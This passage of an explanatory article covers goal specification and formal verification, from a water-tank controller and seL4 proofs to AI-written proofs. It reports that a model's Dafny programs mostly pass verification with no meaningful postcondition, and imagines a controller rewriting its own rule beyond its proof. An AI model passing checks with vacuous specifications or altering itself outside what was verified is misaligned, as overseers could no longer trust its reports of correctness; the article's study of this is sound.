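# Specifying an AI system's goal and verifying that the system keeps pursuing it

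## What is the difference between stating a goal and verifying that a system meets it?

Formal methods are techniques for describing computer systems mathematically and proving facts about them. Engineers use them where a failure would be expensive or deadly, such as in railway signalling, aircraft control and processor design, because a proof covers every case the mathematics allows for, not just the cases someone thought to test. Many people who work on AI safety would like the same kind of assurance for AI systems, with a precise statement of the goal and a proof that the system pursues it and keeps pursuing it.

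Stating a goal means turning something people want into a sentence precise enough to prove things about. Verifying means showing that the system satisfies that sentence. The two jobs are separate, so a team can do one well and the other badly.

### The water tank

The example of a small water tank shows most of what can go wrong. The tank holds 0 to 10 litres and supplies a town. At each time step, an automatic controller opens the inlet valve if the level is 7 litres or less and closes it otherwise. Opening the valve adds 2 litres, and the users draw 0 or 1 litre per step. The specification, meaning the precise statement of what the system must do, is that the level stays between 5 and 9 litres. The intent, meaning what people wanted before anyone wrote it down, is that the town has drinkable water.

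Five things link what the town wants to the water it gets: the intent, the specification, the formal model, the implementation and the behaviour in the world. The formal model is a mathematical description of the system. In the tank's model, the next level equals the present level, plus 2 if the present level is 7 or less, minus whatever the users draw. The implementation is the program running on a chip, with wires to a sensor and a valve. The behaviour is what the system does in the world, which also depends on pipes, rust and people. Proofs are about the formal model, and whether they carry over to the water the town gets depends on the other links.

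### Verification and validation

In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished two checks on this chain, verification and validation. As course slides from UC Irvine word it, an engineer verifies a product by asking "Am I building the product right?" and validates it by asking "Am I building the right product?" The slides also reproduce Boehm's longer definitions, which are narrower. Verification compares the output of one phase of development with the requirements from the phase before, and validation evaluates whether the finished software complies with the software requirements. Under that definition, a product could pass validation by complying with requirements that were wrong from the start. The question is a better guide than the definition because it makes validation a check on whether the specification captures the intent.

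| Link in the chain | What must be true of the tank | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to specification | A level between 5 and 9 is what the town needs | Validation: review by people who know the town |
| Specification to formal model | Every possible run of the arithmetic stays between 5 and 9 | Verification: a proof, which a machine can check |
| Formal model to implementation | The program does what the arithmetic describes | Verification: a proof about the code itself, or testing and review |
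| Implementation to behaviour in the world | Sensor, valve and users act as the engineers assumed | Validation of the assumptions: measurement, inspection, expert judgement |

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, puts the last row under validation, even though it concerns hardware and habits more than anyone's wishes, because validation covers facts about the world as well as requirements. Validation checks whether the developers found and understood all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts, and no calculation settles either question. Verification checks whether the program on its particular computer satisfies its specification, and whether the specification would meet the stated requirements if certain facts about the world hold. Easterbrook calls the first of these verification checks entirely objective, and open to automation in principle, provided that the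 specification is precise enough and the engineers know all the properties of the program and its computer.

### Zave and Jackson's formula

The theory behind this division comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on formal methods for software requirements in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic issues, including what it means to refine a requirement into something a machine can do. They concluded that requirements concern only the environment.

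Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains this with the example of a lift. Passengers want the car to come to their floor. The machine, Jackson's word for what the developers build, can only switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction, and read a sensor at each floor. These events and states are "shared" because they belong to both the machine and the world. Everything else, including the car's movement, depends on how the world behaves. When the motor is on and its direction is set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. After the motor goes off, the car travels another 8 inches and halts. A developer needs to know such facts to write a working lift program.

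The formula ties the pieces together:

K, S ⊢ R

K stands for the environment assumptions, statements about what the world is like whatever the machine does. S is the specification of the machine, in terms of shared events and states only. R is the requirement, the condition that people want to bring about in the world. The symbol ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows from the left by logic. (Notation varies. Jackson writes E for K, while Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, write D and call the whole thing the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.)

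Jackson insists that this is an entailment, not an implication. The implication "if K and S, then R" would be another claim about the environment that someone would have to vouch for. The entailment holds only if R can be deduced from K and S without any further knowledge of the world.

For the tank, the parts are these:

- R: the level is between 5 and 9 litres at every step.
- S: the valve opens exactly when the sensor reads 7 or less.
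- K: the sensor reading equals the level; an open valve adds 2 litres and a closed one adds none; users draw 0 or 1 litre; the level starts between 5 and 9.

Most work on formal verification uses "specification" for whatever statement is to be proved, which for the tank is the level bound. Zave and Jackson reserve the word for what the machine alone must do, so in their formula the level bound is R and the valve rule is S. The distinction matters because a controller has access only to a reading of the level, so it cannot satisfy the level bound alone.

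The bound R follows from K and S by a short proof in temporal logic, the logic of statements about what holds over time. The proof fails without every part of K. For example, if users could draw 5 litres at once, say to put out a fire, a tank at 7 litres could take in 2, lose 5 and end the step at 4.

If K is false, the theorem "R follows from K and S" is still true, and so is any theorem that the program satisfies S. But both describe a world with a working sensor and modest users, and the town's situation is different. The level may still stay in bounds by luck, though the proof no longer gives anyone a reason to expect it. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde adds that the statements in K and S must be consistent with each other. Every conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a careless K could "prove" that any controller keeps the tank safe.

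Real systems fail this way. Van Lamsweerde recounts Jackson's example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. The braking logic apparently relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. On a film of water, a plane can move fast while its wheels do not turn, and this may have caused the accident. The same paper describes an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to go. The machine cannot detect what the driver wants, so the designers use rising engine speed as the sign. The release rule is correctly derived from that assumption, but when the air conditioning starts on a hot day, engine speed rises and the brake releases even though the driver does not want to go.

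### Three ways for the tank to fail

Suppose first that the programmer types 8 where the rule has 7. The valve then opens at a level of 8, and if nobody draws water in that step, the level goes to 10, which is outside the bound. The product fails to match its specification, and verification exists to catch this kind of failure. Testing might miss it. If the testers simulate a town that draws 1 litre at every step, the faulty controller never takes the level above 9, however long the test runs. An attempted proof has to cover the step in which nobody draws water, and it fails there.

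If the threshold is 7 again and the sensor sticks at 5, the controller does exactly what S requires by opening the valve at every step, because the reading is always below 7. The level rises by 1 or 2 litres a step, and the tank overflows within six steps, however much the users draw. The program has no bug, but K contains a false statement, "the sensor reading equals the level".

Something close to this happened at the Taum Sauk power plant in Missouri, where pumps filled a hilltop reservoir whose water was later used to generate electricity. The reservoir failed catastrophically on 14 December 2005. According to Water Power Magazine, state regulators' staff concluded that the plant had pumped in too much water while level sensors that were badly set and had broken free of their anchoring gave no warning. The company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable, and the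 emergency sensors sat too high to help. Rogers and Watkins, of Missouri University of Science and Technology, also list flaws in design and construction and human errors. Still, an assumption about the environment had visibly become false, and the company kept running the plant as if it were true.

The same problem can arise more subtly from the words in a requirement. Jackson asks for a "designation" for each basic term, an informal rule by which people can recognise the thing in the world. One contributing cause of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was a panel light that indicated a valve was shut when it was open. The light tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson argues that an explicit designation for "valve shut" would have made the mistake harder to make. The tank's designers likewise need to designate "level" as the litres of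 water in the tank, not the number on the sensor's wire.

In the last failure, the sensor is accurate, the program is right, the proof is sound and its assumptions are true. The level stays between 5 and 9 litres, but the water is dirty. The town cared about the water's quality, which the specification doesn't mention. More verification would not help, since a proof can only compare the system with the written specification. Someone has to read "between 5 and 9 litres", think about people drinking the water, and notice what is missing. According to *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of research in the field, this kind of checking depends heavily on domain knowledge, which for the tank means knowing about plumbing and bacteria.

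### Why engineers keep the two apart

Separating the goal from its verification is practical because each task can go to whoever or whatever does it best. "The level stays between 5 and 9" is a single line that a town councillor can read and object to. The proof that a real controller keeps the level in that range might run to thousands of steps, but nobody has to read them because a small checking program can confirm each one. Jackson similarly argues that a good specification lets programmers reason about their software without studying the environment, and lets people who know the environment reason about the requirement without studying the software.

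The formula is also useful when a proof fails. Godfrey and colleagues list the possible faults: the requirement is unreasonable, the system does too little, or the engineers have assumed too little about the environment. In their example, a traffic light that never shows green in both directions guarantees that cars won't collide only if we also assume that drivers obey the law and that cars work. Engineers could try to avoid relying on drivers by having steel walls rise out of the road on red, but safety would then depend on the walls and the power supply. Engineers can replace or reduce assumptions, but some always remain. Van Lamsweerde recommends negating each of these, searching for conditions that would make the negation true, and asking experts how likely and how serious each condition is. For the tank's sensor, that search would turn up a jammed float fairly quickly.

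Stating a goal and verifying that a system meets it can't be completely separated. Easterbrook thinks it is worthwhile to separate the problem from its solution, but that nobody fully manages it, because the world changes during the project and the new system itself changes what people want. Jackson likewise requires K to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, so writing K involves a forecast. For example, a town with a reliable tank may take up gardening and draw 3 litres a step. Researchers have also measured how often a proved specification matches what was intended.

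All of this assumes that somebody wrote the controller's rule and that the rule doesn't change. The first assumption fails for a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards. A trained tank controller might not contain "7 or less", only a large table of numbers that usually opens the valve at sensible times, and any proof has to be about those numbers. Its designers may never have written an S, and the reward they used in training is at best a proxy for one. K is also harder to state. "The sensor reading equals the level" is a clear assumption, but a system that works from camera images needs an assumption about which images it will receive, and few people would know how to write that down.

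Verification is harder when a system can rewrite itself. Suppose a water tank's controller can edit its own program, and it raises its level setting from 7 to 8 to keep more water in reserve. The old proof still holds for the original program, but it doesn't cover the new one. To cover such changes, the engineers would have to prove in advance that every program the controller might adopt meets the goal, or trust the controller to check each replacement before giving it control of the valve.

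## How is a goal that must hold over time written down and proved?

The requirement that the tank's level stay between 5 and 9 litres applies at every moment from the start onwards. Such requirements are often written in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for programs in 1977.

Its formulas describe traces. A trace is the sequence of states a system passes through as it runs, and in this logic it never ends. (If a program stops, its last state repeats forever.) The tank's state is its level in whole litres, so one trace might begin 5, 7, 8, 7, 9. Two operators do most of the work:

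- "Always P" is true at a point in a trace if the condition P is true there and at every later point.
- "Eventually P" is true at a point in a trace if P is true there or at some later point.

Logicians write these as □P and ◇P. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first state, and a system satisfies a formula if every trace it can produce does. Here are two goals for the tank:

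always (5 ≤ level ≤ 9)

always (if level < 7, then eventually level ≥ 7)

The first is the familiar bound. The second means that whenever the tank is low, it later refills. Without the "always" in front, the second would apply only to the initial state, so a tank that started full could later run low and stay low.

The order of the operators changes a formula's meaning. "Always eventually P" means that P keeps coming back, however long the system runs, while "eventually always P" means that P becomes true at some point and stays true. An English sentence like "the tank will fill up again" could mean either, or just that the tank fills once more. Neither formula sets a deadline, so a tank that took a million years to refill and then stayed full would satisfy the second.

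### Safety and liveness

The two goals for the tank are of different types, and each type needs its own kind of proof. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that researchers still use. It treats a property as the set of traces that satisfy it. A program has the property if all its traces are in that set.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. More exactly, any trace that breaks the property has a finite beginning that already breaks it, whatever comes afterwards. The bound on the level is a safety property, because once the level has hit 10 at step 40, no later step can make the trace satisfy the bound.

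A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. More exactly, every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies the property. The refilling goal is a liveness property, because a tank that has stood at 5 litres for a year might still fill tomorrow. The continuation can be any sequence of states, including one that this controller would never produce.

Someone watching a running system can catch a violation of a safety property when it happens, but never a violation of a liveness property. Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. For example, "a level below 7 reaches 7 within two steps" is a safety property because two steps are enough to see it fail.

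Many requirements combine a safety property and a liveness property. "The valve stays open until the level reaches 7" means that the valve must not close before the level reaches 7, which is a safety property, and that the level must eventually reach 7, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

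Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. Take any property P, and let C be the set of traces whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. C is a safety property, because any trace outside C has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. C contains all of P, and may also contain extra traces that never satisfy P, even though each of their finite beginnings could be continued in a way that does. In the valve example, the extra traces are those in which the valve stays open forever and the level never reaches 7.

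Let L be the set of all traces except those extras. The traces in both C and L are exactly the traces in P. To show that L is a liveness property, take any finite sequence of states. If it has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, then all its continuations are outside C, so none of them is an extra, and all of them are in L. Either way, the sequence has a continuation in L, as liveness requires.

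The result is useful because engineers already had a method for proving each half. They prove safety properties with invariants and liveness properties by showing that some value cannot keep decreasing forever. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that the definitions of safety and liveness are correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are informal ideas. They argued from examples instead, as one does in validation.

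### Where the formulas come from

Temporal logic is a notation, so somebody still has to decide which formulas to write. Goal-oriented requirements engineering is a discipline for doing this. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* describes it as using goals at every stage of requirements work, from gathering requirements from people to negotiating and revising them. Van Lamsweerde and others developed one of its methods, KAOS, at the University of Oregon and the University of Louvain from 1990.

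An analyst who uses KAOS sorts goals by their shape in time:

- A Maintain goal requires that a condition always holds. For the tank: always (5 ≤ level ≤ 9).
- An Avoid goal requires that a condition never holds. For the tank: always not (level = 10).
- An Achieve goal requires that, whenever some situation arises, a target condition eventually follows. For the tank: always (if level < 7, then eventually level ≥ 7).

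The analyst then breaks each goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a single component can be responsible for each one. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, by van Lamsweerde and Letier, includes humans, devices and software among the possible components. For the tank's Maintain goal, the controller's subgoal is the valve rule, which is S in Zave and Jackson's formula. The sensor, the valve and the users are each responsible for one of the environment assumptions in K.

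The breakdown is correct if the subgoals, together with known facts about the world, imply the parent goal, as in the formula. Writing the assumptions as goals helps because each one then has an owner. If the council doesn't trust the users to draw only 1 litre, it can give that subgoal to a flow limiter in the pipe.

Analysts also work upwards, by asking why the town wants a level between 5 and 9. The town wants drinkable water, so they then work back down and add a subgoal about cleanliness. In this way, the method can help people notice what the level bound leaves out.

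### Two proofs about the tank

To prove the level bound, an engineer shows that it is an invariant, a condition true in every state the system can reach. The engineer does this by induction, showing that the condition is true at the start and that no step can make it false.

The level starts between 5 and 9 by assumption. For the steps there are two cases:

1. If the level is 5, 6 or 7, the valve is open. The tank gains 2 litres and loses 0 or 1, so the next level is between 6 and 9.
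2. If the level is 8 or 9, the valve is closed. The tank gains nothing and loses 0 or 1, so the next level is between 7 and 9.

Any step that starts in the range therefore also ends in it, so the level can never leave the range. Two short calculations prove this for infinitely many traces, each infinitely long.

Induction isn't always this easy. For example, the weaker claim that the level is never exactly 4 is true, but induction can't prove it directly. A level of 3 also satisfies the claim, and from 3 the tank can gain 2 litres, lose 1 and reach 4. The tank never reaches 3, but the claim doesn't rule out a level of 3. The solution is to prove something stronger, such as the full bound, and deduce the weaker claim from it. Finding strong enough invariants takes most of the effort in large proofs.

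The refilling goal needs a different kind of argument, based on a ranking function, which gives each state a number that falls at every step until the good thing happens. For the tank, 7 minus the level works, so the rank is 2 at a level of 5 and 1 at a level of 6. While the level is below 7, the valve is open and the level rises by at least 1 each step, so the rank falls by at least 1. The rank is a whole number, so it must eventually reach zero or less, and the level is then at least 7. The level may jump from 6 to 8, so "reaches 7" has to mean "reaches at least 7". Since the rank is never more than 2, the argument also proves that the level gets there within two steps.

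The two proofs rely on the environment assumptions to different degrees. Suppose the users can draw up to 2 litres per step. The bound still holds, because from 5, 6 or 7 the next level is between 5 and 9, and from 8 or 9 it is between 6 and 9. But the refilling goal fails, because a tank at 5 litres can gain 2 and lose 2 at every step and stay at 5 forever. An engineer who checked only the safety property would miss this failure.

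### Model checking and theorem proving

People can do the tank's proofs by hand, but not those of a real program. Two approaches hand much of the work to computers.

A model checker is a program that takes a formal model (not an AI model) and a temporal formula and searches every state the system can reach, so no human has to think of an invariant. For the tank, it starts from the five permitted levels, works out the two possible next levels for each, finds that all ten steps stay in the range, and stops.

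If the formula is false, the checker produces a counterexample, a trace that violates it. With the threshold mistyped as 8, the counterexample is "8, then 10", which shows the engineer that the valve was open when it should have been closed. For a violated liveness property in a system with finitely many states, the counterexample is a path that ends in a loop. In the town where users can draw 2 litres, the loop keeps the tank at 5 forever.

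The trouble is that the number of states grows quickly, which is called the state explosion. One tank has 5 reachable levels, but 20 independent tanks have 5<sup>20</sup> combinations, about 95 trillion. Two 32-bit numbers in a program's memory have even more. In *Verification and seL4*, a university lecture, Heiser (2019) says that model checking proves specific properties and cannot generally prove code correct. He mentions an exception, Hyperkernel, a project whose automatic tools fully verified a simple system.

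In interactive theorem proving, a person works out the argument and a program called a proof assistant checks every step and fills in routine ones. A proof can cover infinitely many states because it uses symbols to represent them. For example, if the tank's threshold is any whole number t that is at least 2, instead of 7, and the tank is tall enough, the same two cases show that a level that starts between t − 2 and t + 2 stays there. A model checker that works through actual levels would need a separate run for each t.

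Proving that a goal holds over time takes labour by people with rare skills. The need for that labour is falling, since Claude, an AI model, has proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

### Refinement

A program contains thousands of details that have nothing to do with its goal, such as how it lays out lists in memory. Refinement lets engineers prove that a simple description meets the goal and then carry the result over to the program. A detailed description refines a simpler one if the simpler one allows every behaviour of the detailed one.

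Suppose the tank's specification is looser than the valve rule. The valve must be open at 5 or 6 and closed at 8 or 9, and may be either at 7. The bound still holds, since a closed valve at 7 leads to 6 or 7. The program "open at 7 or less" refines this specification, and so does "open at 6 or less". Every trace of either program is also a trace of the specification, so any property that holds for all the specification's traces also holds for the program's. The mistyped program "open at 8 or less" doesn't refine the specification, because it opens the valve at 8.

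Engineers usually prove refinement by forward simulation. They first define how the program's states correspond to the specification's. For example, if the chip stores the level in tenths of a litre, 70 in memory corresponds to 7 litres. Then they show that for each step the program can take, the specification allows a step that leads to a corresponding state. This is again induction, on pairs of states.

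### seL4

The best-known proof of this sort is about seL4, a microkernel. An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, and a fault there can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel is a kernel kept as small as possible. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code refine a specification of what the kernel should do. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for a complete general-purpose kernel.

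They used three descriptions. The abstract specification states what each operation does but not how. The executable specification, which they generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures. The third description is the C code. They proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

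The levels differ in how they describe the scheduler, which decides what runs next on the processor. In the abstract specification, it may pick any task that is ready to run, or the idle task. The executable specification fixes a scheme in which tasks have priorities and those of equal priority take turns. The C code implements that scheme with pointers and arrays. Any theorem about what holds before and after each operation of the abstract scheduler is then also true of the C code.

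As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, and every request to it finishes and returns control to the program that made it. In the formal model, a user program can change anything it has access to in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

Most of the work went into invariants, which took about 80 percent of the effort in the first stage, between the two specifications. The team proved over 150 of them, from "the idle task is always in the idle state" to complicated statements about which permissions exist in memory. Some are briefly false partway through an operation, such as adding an item to a linked list, and the team had to prove that the operation restores them.

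The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 and the other 9 on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The team estimated that a second kernel would need 8 person-years for code and proof together, twice the estimated effort of building seL4 by ordinary means. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code.

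Student projects and a port to another processor uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144. Most had simple causes, like typing mistakes or a misread specification. In one case, the hardware used the value 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but one line of the kernel tested for a different value. Many of these mistakes could still have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

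Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They proved that the machine code does what the C code means, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and that the kernel enforces access control and controls the flow of information. Confidentiality needed separate treatment because it isn't a property of single traces. Checking whether a program can learn a secret means comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original project, completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026. The proofs apply to seL4 on a single processor core.

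### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The main ones are that the hardware works as the formal model describes, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct (on Arm), that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a good initial state. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, by which a program might infer a secret from how long something takes.

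The proof assistant reads the kernel as one large C file. According to *Which code is verified?*, a post on the project's forum, the proof fails if the kernel calls a function in that file that has neither a proof nor an explicit assumption.

The defects found since 2009 roughly match this division. The seL4 project reports no functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the code that relies on assumptions about hardware. Outside researchers found a similar pattern in CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. They tested it with random programs for about six years of processor time, and in its verified parts they did not find the kind of error that they found in every other compiler they tested.

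A serious bug in seL4 came to light in July 2026. According to the release notes for version 16.0.0 (seL4, 2026), it let a program with certain permissions crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. All earlier versions had the bug, including verified ones. The kernel could try to clean the cache for memory that was no longer accessible, and the proof assumed that cache operations were correct. The theorem was still true, but one of its assumptions was false, as with the tank's stuck sensor. Some weeks later the seL4 project released another version after auditing the code that the proofs don't cover, with help from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

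I would not read the July bug as evidence against proof.

The list of assumptions had shown where a fault could still be, and a few thousand lines are easier to audit than the whole kernel.

### When the code changes

The proof is about one particular text, so every edit to the kernel raises the question of how much to prove again. Klein and colleagues kept track of this during the project:

| Change to the kernel | Size of the change | Work to restore the proof |
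|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations with no visible effect | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new operation that bundles existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype's code modified, another 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

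The last row shows that the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. The kernel had tightly restricted when permissions could appear or disappear, and many invariants depended on those restrictions. The new permissions appeared and disappeared all the time. Some conditions that the old proof needed were false for the new code, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

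In June 2026, Proofcraft finished the correctness proof, for one type of processor, of a version of seL4 that can guarantee processor time to critical tasks. Adding this feature had changed much of the kernel, and the proof took years. In the same month, the company delivered a more flexible way to divide processor time between applications, and its proof. Until then, the information-flow proof had required a schedule fixed when the kernel was compiled.

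An analysis can also become impossible to reproduce even if the program stays the same. In 2011, researchers established upper limits on how long seL4's operations take. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that by about 2017 nobody could reproduce the result, because the software tool behind it had no maintainer and there was no reliable timing data for the processor. Sillitoe's project is rebuilding the analysis for another processor.

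All these proofs hold for every future step only because the program's code doesn't change. The two cases in the tank's induction cover step one million because the valve still follows the same rule as at step one. Likewise, the formal model of seL4 includes every step the C code can take, but no step that changes the code itself.

Even for seL4, the claim that the kernel's code stays fixed rests partly on an assumption about the environment. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or work correctly, and engineers who use them have to verify the driver software separately.

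## How often does a proved specification say what people meant?

A proof checker cannot check whether a specification, written by people or by an AI model, matches what people wanted. When proofs took years of expert work, as seL4's did, few people would start one without first asking whether the theorem was the right one, which gave some protection against wrong specifications. AI models now write proofs in weeks or hours, and they often write the specification too. Researchers have begun to measure how often such specifications differ from what people meant, and in most of their studies the specifications often did.

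### Proofs in weeks

Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries were based on fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test can only show that the inputs it tried were harmless. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, restated the outcome each test checks for as a property of the compiled program, and Claude tried to prove the property for all inputs up to a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and succeeded for 239 entry points. For any input under 64 MB, each of these programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

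*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs written in Rocq, the language of a proof assistant. The Russian news site OpenNET reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or more than 30 per instruction. Rocq's checking program checked all the proofs.

The theorems are about a formal model of a single-threaded program running on a RISC-V processor, with a simplified Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Compiling the same library for a laptop with another type of processor produces different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. The property also doesn't require correct output, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it as long as it exited normally.

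Google DeepMind tried to prove a more specific property in November 2026. Its system AlphaProof Code proved security guarantees about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the target as a small command-line program that uses the library to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages. The work took four weeks. Published figures for the proof's length differ. EconoTimes cites the research paper for a figure of about 6.5 million lines of Lean, the language of another proof assistant, while the summary of DeepMind's announcement (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives "over three million".

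The theorems state, among other things, that outsiders can't read or forge messages, and that stealing a key today doesn't expose yesterday's messages. According to Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, AI models translated these goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one before the proof work began. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about cryptography. One of the proofs, about an attacker with a quantum computer, is symbolic. Symbolic proofs usually treat encryption as perfect, so that an attacker without the key learns nothing. The other proofs allow the attacker to compute and guess, but assume that the basic cryptographic operations withstand these attacks. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the team left out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and attacks through side effects such as timing.

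Costs have fallen in the same way for smaller projects. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of that code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a full verification that took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99.

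The second of these figures depends on people first supplying the library's contracts, which state what each public function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its output, and a set of facts that the system could take for granted. This condition matters more than the price. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), a proof about a processor design, divides the work in the same way. Agents wrote most of the proof and could freely change its invariants and intermediate steps, because none of these affect the final theorem, but they needed the researchers' approval to change the specification.

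When nobody supplies contracts, AI and automation are mostly used to prove properties that every program should have. Volunteers and companies have been verifying the standard library of the programming language Rust, which nearly all Rust programs use. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that a tool called Autoharness generated 16,748 small proof tasks without human help, and that a verifier completed 11,970 of them. Each completed proof showed that a piece of code avoids certain kinds of undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose results the language does not define. People and tools together verified only 989 functions against a contract specific to the function. The Rust Foundation says the number of hand-written contracts stopped growing around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library.

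### The largest number in a list

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can be both verified and wrong, using the task of returning the largest number in a list. Its examples are in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer can add a postcondition, a statement that must be true whenever the program finishes, and the verifier tries to prove it.

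Without a postcondition, the verifier proves only that the program finishes and never reads past the end of the list. It then reports success, even if the program returns the smallest number when people wanted the largest.

Now suppose there is a postcondition called MaxCorrect, and that MaxCorrect means only this:

result ≥ 0

A program that ignores the list and returns 0 satisfies the postcondition. For the list 5, 3, 7, it returns 0, and the proof only has to show that 0 ≥ 0. The postcondition's name may reassure a reader, but the verifier uses only its definition.

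A better attempt would be "the result is at least as large as every number in the list", but a program could satisfy that by adding up the numbers, ignoring minus signs, and returning 15. "The result is one of the numbers in the list" isn't enough on its own either, because a program could always return the first number, here 5. Only 7 satisfies both statements. The specification also needs a precondition that the list isn't empty, because an empty list has no number to return. Even for a task this small, a correct specification has three parts.

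### Three checks on a verified program

Vempaty and colleagues separate three questions that a single "verified" label runs together:

1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does at least one postcondition refer to something defined in the specification?
3. Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

A simple program can answer the second question in under 10 milliseconds by searching the postconditions for the name of any condition or function that the specification defines.

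They first applied this check to a method that other researchers published in 2025. In that method, an AI model writes a Dafny program, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They reproduced the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming exercises, with ten attempts per exercise.

| Exercises | Attempts | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification |
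|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

Most of these programs, like the first version of the list example, have no postcondition, so the verifier had nothing to prove about their results. On HumanEval, 92.6% of attempts still passed the basic tests. On LiveCodeBench, where the exercises are harder, 92.2% passed the verifier but only 55.2% passed the tests.

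Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the published method for this, but they object to summarising such a method by the share of programs that the verifier accepts. The example in the method's instructions to the model had no postcondition, and the model copied that pattern. The example contained some expected results, but Dafny assumes those during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

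They also warn that the 1.9% is not the share of specifications with any content. A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" may be complete, yet it fails the second check because it doesn't name anything from a separate specification. A condition that is true of everything passes if it has a name. The 5.3% with any postcondition is therefore the safer figure to quote for HumanEval, since a program without a postcondition can't have a proof about its result.

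Their own system rejects any component that fails the second check, so they could look for failures of the third kind by running the fully verified programs on tests the system had not seen. In one set of exercises in Rust, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%). In another, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%). These failures could come from weak specifications, the translation from Dafny to Rust, or the tests themselves, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

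Of the 1,545 verified programs in the second set, 1,316 passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the specifications of those 1,316 programs, testing whether each precondition was equivalent to a reference version and whether each postcondition accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535, about a third of the verified programs, passed everything. The evaluation may be too strict in places, because it also rejects a precondition that demands less of the inputs than the reference does, even though a proof from weaker assumptions is better. All these figures come from one model, so they don't show how others would do.

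### A theorem with an impossible hypothesis

A specification can also fail because its assumptions can never be true. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, give an example in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). It comes from FaithformBench, a test by Cornish and colleagues of AI models that translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language. The model received this step, which is wrong on purpose:

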